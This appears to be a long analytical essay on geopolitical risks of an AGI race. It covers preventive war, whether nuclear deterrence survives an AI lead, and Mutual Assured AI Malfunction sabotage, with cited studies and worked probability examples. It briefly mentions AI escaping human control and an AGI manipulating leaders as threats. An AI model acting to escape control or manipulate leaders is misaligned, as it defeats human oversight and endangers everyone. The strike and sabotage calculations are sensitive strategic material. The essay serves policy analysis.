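The theory about states that fear decline applies to a state trying to preserve its AGI monopoly as well as to one trying to prevent a rival's, because the monopolist's position will decline as soon as a rival gets close. The monopolist also has more to gain from a war today, because it starts from a stronger position. In the two-year example, a leader whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 expects 1.44 from attacking and at most 1.37 from waiting. A follower whose chance is about to fall just as far, from 0.5 to zero, expects 0.9 from attacking and would get 1.1 from a sufficiently generous deal.

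This difference shrinks as states give more weight to the future, and it disappears in Powell's condition for very patient states. A follower that expects the leader's advantage to fade in a few years can wait, but one that thinks the first AGI will give its owner a permanent advantage has nearly as much reason to attack as a monopolist does.

There is only weak historical support for the idea that a monopolist would attack to preserve its monopoly, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. However, American officials underestimated how soon the Soviets would have a bomb, so they may never have felt that they had to decide whether to attack.

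### The "Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2024) is much more pessimistic, arguing that a government that accepts the case for the United States racing to superintelligence must also accept that the race could start a war between great powers. The case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, other states can work this out too, and they have every reason to stop the leader before it finishes, whether by sabotage or by force.

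Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race, but they are less sure that it would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is also hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity.

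They still see reasons to worry. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's best systems are evidently going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves the next generation of AI faster and faster. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might expect to win.

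All three papers accept that leaders would be tempted to attack if they believed a rival's AI lead would give it a decisive and lasting advantage. They disagree about whether leaders will believe this in time to act. Katzke and Futerman assume they will, because the people they are arguing against assume it. Burdette and Demelash treat it as one possibility among several. Rendall and colleagues expect that leaders won't believe it for now, but think events could change that.

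*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a good argument against racing for military dominance, but a poor forecast of what governments will do. A state can spend heavily on AI for commercial reasons without believing that the winner will rule the world. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If Beijing doubts that winning would bring that much power, it has little reason to go to war over AI.

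Belief in powerful AI can therefore be dangerous in itself. Clark asks whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about what such AI might do or to say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Silence has a drawback too. Rendall and colleagues point out that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. It might be better to tell leaders about that risk than about military dominance. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation.

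Shared danger doesn't always favour peace, though. A government that thought a rival's project might kill everyone would have a reason to attack it even if it trusted the rival's intentions completely.

### Belief in a large and lasting shift

Experts disagree on how large and how fast the shift will be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Forecast dates have since moved much earlier. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Sceptics answer that even brilliant inventions still have to be procured and produced.

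Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other, which would limit how often even a perfect intelligence could win easily. Preventive conflict over AGI should therefore be unlikely "to the extent that policymakers share these conclusions". That condition matters because leaders act on what they believe, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

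A RAND exercise suggests that policymakers' beliefs about AGI could affect how aggressively they respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. A disagreement about the definition could therefore affect a decision about whether to use force. However, the participants bore none of the consequences, so they may have been bolder than a real cabinet would be.

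Disputed forecasts can make leaders more willing to act or more cautious. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (geopolitical risks in a race to AGI) concludes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether waiting is safe. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a rival's AI will give the rival a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 0.6 for the government. Attacking now is sure to work but means a loss of 0.1. If the government can wait a year, learn the truth and still attack, waiting has an expected loss of 0.025, because three times out of four it never has to attack. If it has the same doubts but the opportunity to attack will be gone in a year, waiting has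 an expected loss of 0.15, so the government attacks now.

### A visible window

A government can attack preventively only if it becomes convinced of the danger before its rival grows too strong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the American transition to superintelligence took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and react. A sudden jump, perhaps from a breakthrough in algorithms, could catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

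Faster AI progress makes each year's shift in power larger, which strengthens the reason to attack, but it also shortens the time in which an attack is possible. The two sides can adjust their bargain as they go if AI takes thirty years to change the balance of power, whereas if it takes a weekend, a rival would attack too late or not at all. A transition of a year or two might be the most dangerous, because it would be fast enough to frighten a government but slow enough to let it plan an attack.

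The window is also hard to identify, because a rival can't tell when the systems inside a data centre begin to improve themselves. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors, and its silence might mean that a project has failed or that it has succeeded. A government may therefore wait too long for proof, or act without it and be wrong in the way Debs and Monteiro describe.

Some American analysts are already discussing preventive attack. CNAS has examined what policymakers would face at each stage, from neither the United States nor China having AGI to both having it. Jacob Stokes, who studies China at CNAS, has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI first, or close to it, Washington should consider extreme measures. These include military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China's system is finished. This falls well short of recommending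 strikes, but Chinese planners can read such reports.

### A feasible attack

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But damaging a few sites is much easier than stopping a national AI programme.

Suppose the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and is buying chips fast enough to have 30 million in a year. An attack then destroys half of its stock. If the factories keep producing and the leader has somewhere to put the new chips, it will still have 25 million at the end of the year, about two months later than it would have without the attack. The real delay would be longer, since buildings and power connections take time to replace. Even so, the attacker would be taking an enormous risk for a short delay.

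The leader can make an attack even less attractive by protecting its data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend making them "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Wohlstetter gave the same advice about bombers, which, unlike chips, could also be used to retaliate.

Cyberattacks would be cheaper and easier to deny than bombing, but Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether they would work. Neither would erase what the rival's researchers already know. If a stolen or hidden copy of the best model survived, the attacker might destroy a great deal of computing power without removing the capability it feared.

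### A bearable reply

An attack on another great power's economy invites retaliation with conventional and perhaps nuclear weapons. In Powell's terms, the larger the share of the benefits that war would destroy, the larger the shift in power must be before fighting makes sense. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, even patient states would not fight over a shift that took one side from no chance of winning to certain victory. A nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half, if the weapons still worked after the attack.

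Leaders don't always expect the worst response, however. They might hope that a strike on a few buildings, announced as limited, would bring only a limited response. The attacked government would have to decide, probably within hours, whether a strike on its most valuable industry was really limited.

How much the weaker side values peace also depends on how it expects a stronger rival to treat it. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because it didn't expect the Americans to use their strength against it. For the same reason, nobody expects Canada to attack American data centres. China and the United States trust each other much less. If each assumes that the other will make intolerable demands once it can, a smaller shift in power is enough to tempt one of them to attack.

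### What Taiwan adds

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

A blockade of Taiwan could also set the leader back further than an attack on its data centres. If the blockade stopped the leader from getting any new chips for a year, its stock would stay at 10 million H100-equivalents instead of growing to 30 million. It would lose a full year of growth, whereas destroying half of its stock in the earlier example set it back two months. Because a blockade would not hit targets on American soil, the attacker might expect a response that is easier to bear.

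Taiwan fits a form of the commitment problem that arises when the thing in dispute affects both sides' future power. Powell connects this form with preventive war, and his examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding such territory strengthens the other side, which leads to further demands. If whoever controls Taiwan's factories also controls the growth of AI, a compromise over the island is harder to reach than one over other territory of the same size.

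A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would slow AI development in the United States, but it wouldn't soon put China ahead, because Chinese factories produce far fewer AI chips than TSMC does. It would also hurt the world economy, including China's. China has wanted control of Taiwan since long before the island made AI chips, so a war over Taiwan wouldn't necessarily be caused by AI.

As long as Chinese companies can buy chips made in Taiwan, Beijing has a reason to keep the factories running. American export controls weaken that reason, because the fewer chips those companies can buy, the less Beijing would lose by shutting the factories down.

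## Would nuclear weapons still deter a state with a large AI lead?

Any plan to attack a nuclear power, even with AI-designed weapons, must account for nuclear retaliation. As long as the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities, war would be devastating for the attacker and the bargaining range stays wide. Even a very large lead in compute then gives a state only limited power to coerce. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude that deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race, because the winner won't "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and the race is dangerous whoever wins if AGI breaks it.

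In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon uses North Korea as an example of how much inequality between states nuclear weapons can offset. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea, and the combined economy of South Korea and the United States is about a thousand times larger than its own. Before 1945, he writes, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another one. Today its missiles make it fairly safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite American superiority.

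Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size, strength and skill decide the winner. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually does when its own survival is at stake.

A state with a large AI lead has more freedom in conflicts where neither side would risk a nuclear attack on its cities. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win many such wars by conventional means. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the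 South China Sea. Taiwan is harder to classify because both sides care about it so much.

### What a disarming strike would have to do

To escape retaliation, the leading state would need to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or stop whatever the rival launched afterwards. It would probably have to do some of both.

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. The ocean is also getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. Each can carry as many as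 200 warheads, so missing just one could be enough to make a disarming first strike fail.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can move at night or under cloud and hide in tunnels. Missile silos don't move, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and a silo can fire sooner than any other launcher. The attacker would have to hit all these targets at nearly the same time, because a government that saw the first explosions could launch its remaining missiles.

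Destroying the rival's command system might delay retaliation but wouldn't reliably prevent it. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead.

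Missile defence would then have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in roughly half an hour. The United States has 44 interceptors against such missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If misses are independent, a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead requires six interceptors. All 44 could therefore cover seven warheads, fewer than a single submarine carries.

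### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear targets, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that no target survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. There is also a 37 per cent chance that exactly one survives and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker's chance of missing any given target would have to be no more than about one in 950.

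The defender can lower the attacker's odds just by adding targets. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying all of them is 13 per cent with 200 targets and 2 per cent with 400. However, the targets have to be separate. If a country's only weapons were on five submarines at sea, the same attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, however many warheads they carried.

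Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because one piece of bad intelligence or one faulty program could leave many targets intact at once. The table keeps the average chance of destroying a target at 99 per cent and changes only how the failures are related.

| How failures are related | Chance that none survives | What happens when the strike fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | Usually one or two targets survive |
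| Partly shared | 81% | About half the time, around nine survive |
| Entirely shared | 99% | All 100 survive |

In the second row, the attacker's methods have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the defender has found a way to deceive the attacker, and the chance falls to 90.9 per cent. Shared failures thus make complete success more likely, but also make the failures worse. The attacker would have to estimate how likely a shared failure is without ever having carried out the attack.

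*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) provides a way to estimate how tempting these odds would be. Suppose a successful attack wins a prize worth *V*, a failed attack brings retaliation that does damage *D*, and the chance of success is *π*. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, the paper's model implies that attacking beats doing nothing only if *V* is greater than *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*. If the chance of success is 37 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 1.7 times the damage from retaliation, but if the chance is 90 per cent, it need only be worth more than a ninth of that damage.

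The paper then claims that an AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. But a loser whose missiles still worked could inflict the same *D* as before. The paper assumes that AGI would neutralize nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

### The case that deterrence survives

Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make anyone confident that a disarming strike would succeed. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in a single attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. AI could improve simulations of the strike, but their builders would have to guess at much of what the defender was hiding, and nobody could tell whether the resulting forecasts were more accurate. Cyberattacks on command systems have the same problem, because an attacker who tested its malware on the real network might give itself away or appear to have started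 a war.

Fearon also lists limits that more intelligence doesn't remove. AGI can't send anything faster than light, and it can't predict a coin toss made in private, so a general who tosses coins to choose a route will stay unpredictable at least until the order goes out. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be computationally impossible, however good the computer. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding and, as Lonergan reports, thinks it could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

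Many countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. If submarines could ever no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory or send them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles.

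Cold War history gives this optimism some support, but also reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks the Soviets were slow to adapt, yet the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

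A leader would also have to trust the plan. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that report could mean firing hundreds of nuclear weapons. The president would have a good idea of what would happen if the strike failed, but nobody knows how bad it would be if a rival won the AI race.

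These arguments are convincing for a slow or moderate advance in AI but weaker for a very fast one, because nearly all the countermeasures require the defender to notice the danger and have time to respond. Fearon concedes that if only one side could disable its enemy's communications, its conventional forces could benefit greatly in the short run. He also has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

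### The case that a lead could break it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligence could find nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure he is wrong, but they object that commentators too often assume AI will be able to do anything.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses the competition even if the interceptor works. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this cost disadvantage by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace equipment is engineering, paperwork and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but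 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

With cheaper hardware, the leading state could detect the faint wakes of submarines from satellites and follow individual submarines with underwater drones. The same satellites could find missile trucks. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles launched by any weapons that survived. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build all this.

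Some of the argument does not depend on AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making arsenals vulnerable. Pimpale reads their 2017 work as implying that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a strike on nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands. A government might then be more willing to consider such a strike. The estimate excludes retaliation, which could kill far more people even if only a few missiles survived.

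Pimpale considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, when missile trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. If only five submarines were at sea, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance against each would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five. It would also have to hit everything on land in time. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders might need more than 15 to order a reply. In a crisis, when an attacker would have a more obvious reason to strike, the trucks and submarines would disperse and the attack would become much harder.

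AI could plausibly make interceptors cheaper, but it is doubtful that costs would fall far enough. Pimpale expects AI to cut hardware costs tenfold, which would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. His example needs a hundredfold cut. He illustrates the potential savings with two American rocket companies that spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI eliminated those expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, which include materials and factory work, would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

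Orbital defence is also difficult because satellites are spread around the whole planet, while a rival can fire all its missiles from one region. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors. At that ratio, Pimpale's hypothetical constellation of about 100,000 could stop at most about 60 such missiles launched together, and fewer if they accelerated faster.

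The optimists and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether a poorer defender can keep up. The optimists think it can, because hiding will stay much easier than finding. Pimpale thinks a large enough gap in AI would outweigh that advantage, because the defender's countermeasures also cost money and a leader with better AI can answer each one faster and more cheaply.

The time needed to rebuild nuclear forces partly supports his argument. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A defender with two to five years to respond couldn't rely on a new submarine design, though it could probably build decoys and tunnels.

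The size of the lead also matters. Through 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by about seven months on average. If China could use equally capable AI that soon after the United States did, it would have the technology well before the Americans finished a two-year building programme, and the United States would be unlikely to be able to disarm it. The lead would become dangerous if AI began to improve itself and the gap grew to several years, or if China had the models but too few chips to run them on military research.

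*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will become obsolete over time and perhaps collapse, as the Soviet Union did. It argues that small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time, which is useful only if it can develop or obtain AI of its own. North Korea complicates the prediction of slow decline, because it has survived decades of economic inferiority, although partly with Chinese food and coal.

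### How much damage is unacceptable?

Even a strike that left some enemy weapons intact might be useful to the attacker. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer can hit the United States. Its supporters think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Most academic specialists disagree, as Winter-Levy explains. If AI allowed the United States to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating.

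China is expected to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from roughly 600 today. Destroying 90 per cent of the larger arsenal would leave 150, more than enough to destroy every large American city if they could be launched. Destroying 99 per cent would leave 15. Technical studies can't determine how many cities a leader would be willing to lose, but some governments might risk retaliation from 15 warheads if they thought a rival was about to win control of the world.

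### Fear of a strike that would fail

A country can behave dangerously merely because it thinks it might be vulnerable. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about Schelling's reciprocal fear of attack in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues make the same point, adding that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch.

Some advances would also be hard to see. A rival could watch the United States launch thousands of satellites, but it might not know that American analysts had suddenly become much better at interpreting data they already had. It could therefore miss a real danger or imagine a false one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes such intelligence work among the ways AI could undermine deterrence, along with autonomous weapons that attack command systems very quickly.

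Building more weapons is a reasonable response, because doubling the number of separate targets in the earlier example cuts the chance of a disarming strike from 37 to 13 per cent. But the rival may see the new weapons as a threat and build more of its own. Other responses raise the risk of accidents. A frightened government could send its missile trucks out faster and more often, let junior officers launch, or automate the decision to launch. It could also launch on warning, before any warhead had landed, which is risky because there have been several false alarms.

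Small changes in the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war add up. As an invented example, if a cautious posture carried a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental war each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 2 per cent. If a quicker posture raised the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the 20-year chance would be about 18 per cent. A country that adopted the quicker posture to protect its arsenal could make the arsenal almost impossible to destroy and still end up less safe.

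States might also automate their nuclear weapons to make their threats more convincing. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the British Parliament and the public imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that governments could automate nuclear weapons to coerce others as well as to protect themselves. Survey answers are weak evidence of what ministers would do in a real crisis, but a government planning such a threat might still believe them.

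### Does nuclear superiority give a state leverage?

No state has yet used AI to disarm another, so the best available statistics compare countries with more, fewer or no nuclear weapons. Two studies published in the same journal issue in 2013 disagree on whether a nuclear advantage helps.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examines 20 crises between nuclear-armed opponents, involving 26 pairs of states. The state with more warheads achieved its goals in 54 per cent of these pairs, compared with 15 per cent for the state with fewer. Kroenig argues that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks in a crisis. This is close to the reasoning behind damage limitation. If he is right, a state whose AI could destroy many but not all of its rival's weapons would have an advantage.

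However, the sample is small. The percentages represent about 14 successes against four, so the two sides would be equal if five of the 14 were credited to the other side. Some crises also contributed more than one pair to the sample, and states with more warheads tend to have other advantages.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something, such as give up territory. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. These figures give no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though they don't show that the weapons make threats less effective either, since nuclear states may demand more. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that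 using one would seriously harm the attacker's own interests.

Both results could be right, because Kroenig counted a state as successful if it kept what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change. Many of the targets in their study had no nuclear weapons, which makes the low success rate more striking. If an AI lead works like a larger arsenal, it may do more to help a state hold firm in a crisis than to help it take things from others.

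Researchers also disagree about whether unequal pairs of states fight more. Robert Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) challenged both findings in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They pointed out that earlier estimates implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An estimate that large is a reason to doubt the method. Very few pairs of states have nuclear weapons and they have hardly ever fought, so a standard statistical model can make the effect look almost unlimited.

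Bell and Miller used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference in the risk of war for pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons. They found no increase in that risk for pairs in which only one state did, but these pairs had more low-level conflict. They think this is because states pursue wider interests once they have nuclear weapons. With so few wars to study, their result can't rule out a large effect of nuclear weapons on peace.

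If AI made one side's arsenal useless, two nuclear rivals would start to resemble the pairs in these studies where only one state has nuclear weapons. The record suggests that the stronger state would then interfere more in its rival's affairs without necessarily going to war. But most of the non-nuclear states in the data had never had nuclear weapons. A great power that had just lost its deterrent would know how to build another, and its rival would have a strong reason to stop it.

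## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make its own nuclear weapons useless would want to stop the project before it finished. It could do so by open war or, less drastically, by sabotage. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from bidding for AI dominance. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

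### Why MAIM might be the default

A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate all the others if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Rivals are in danger either way, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to disable the project rather than wait. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that rivals already have the means. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Spy agencies and cyber commands also routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. On this view, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can arise without a treaty.

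Under the proposal, rivals would start with covert interference and could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. The early steps give the target a chance to back down.

Such a standoff could easily go wrong, so the proposal includes measures to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for superintelligence. They would also gradually supplement spying with inspections.

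Governments have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar regime called "Threat of Sabotage", cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. North Korea still built a bomb, and the targets were all weaker states or wartime enemies, so none of these cases tested whether two nuclear powers could sabotage each other and stay at peace.

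IAPS distinguishes whether MAIM will happen from whether it should, and estimates the chance that it will. It gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, IAPS gives a 60 per cent chance that it will respond with sabotage that sets American AI back by at least six months. If that happens, it gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps happen. The result is sensitive to the estimates, and adding ten points to each raises it to 39 per cent. That is still below half, even though each step would be at least 70 per cent likely.

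### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack on it | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Main method of deterrence | Punishment | Denial |
| What has to stay safe | Each side's ability to retaliate | Nothing; AI projects have to stay vulnerable |
| What success would bring | No nuclear attack | Some years of delay |

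Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this and say they compared MAIM with MAD to help readers understand it. They call MAIM "preemption" and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In standard strategic terms, most of MAIM would be preventive rather than preemptive.

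MAIM is meant to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify, rather than to keep the peace permanently. It can therefore succeed without lasting as long as nuclear deterrence has, but only if governments use the time to reach such an arrangement.

### The saboteur's choice

For the threat to be believable, sabotage must be worth more to the saboteur than it costs. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works and *L* the loss that the saboteur avoids if it does. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation and *R* the damage that retaliation would do. Ignoring the cost of the operation itself, sabotage pays when

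*s* × *L* > *r* × *R*.

The table applies this to a leader and a laggard, using invented numbers on a scale where 1 is everything a state has at stake.

| Saboteur and method | *s* | *L* | Expected gain | *r* | *R* | Expected retaliation | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, covert | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Laggard, missiles | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | No |
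| Leader, covert | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | No |

The laggard has more to fear from the leader's project than the leader has from the laggard's, so only the laggard gains from covert sabotage. A missile strike is more likely to work but also much more likely to bring retaliation. If the laggard became convinced that it was about to lose nearly everything, raising *L* to 0.9, a missile strike would become worthwhile too, with an expected gain of 0.45. The leader's position would also change if the laggard was about to catch up, or if the leader thought the laggard might lose control of its AI.

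A low chance of success does not protect against attacks that are cheap and hard to trace. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, noting that some attacks on AI would need very little investment. A covert operation with a 5 per cent chance of success would have an expected gain of 0.03 for the laggard. If the chance of retaliation were only 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.01, so the laggard would go ahead.

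MAIM also works only if the builder prefers to stop. Suppose the builder gains *G* if its project survives and loses *K*, mainly the money it has spent, if sabotage succeeds, which happens with probability *s*. It does better to continue as long as (1 − *s*) × *G* is greater than *s* × *K*. With *G* at 0.6 and *K* at 0.1, that is true unless *s* is above 86 per cent. In the table *s* is at most 50 per cent, so the builder would still do better to continue, even though sabotage would be rational for the laggard.

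Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman raised a version of this objection in an earlier essay. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop the builder. The builder would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods, and if it kept going despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they are weaker than deterrence, since most come from slowing the builder down or learning about it.

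A saboteur can make the builder stop at a lower chance of successful sabotage by threatening something besides the project. If this raises *K* from 0.1 to 0.6, the builder should stop once that chance exceeds 50 per cent. But the threat then works mainly by punishment, and it relies on the upper steps of the escalation ladder, where a war is most likely to start.

### What a delay is worth

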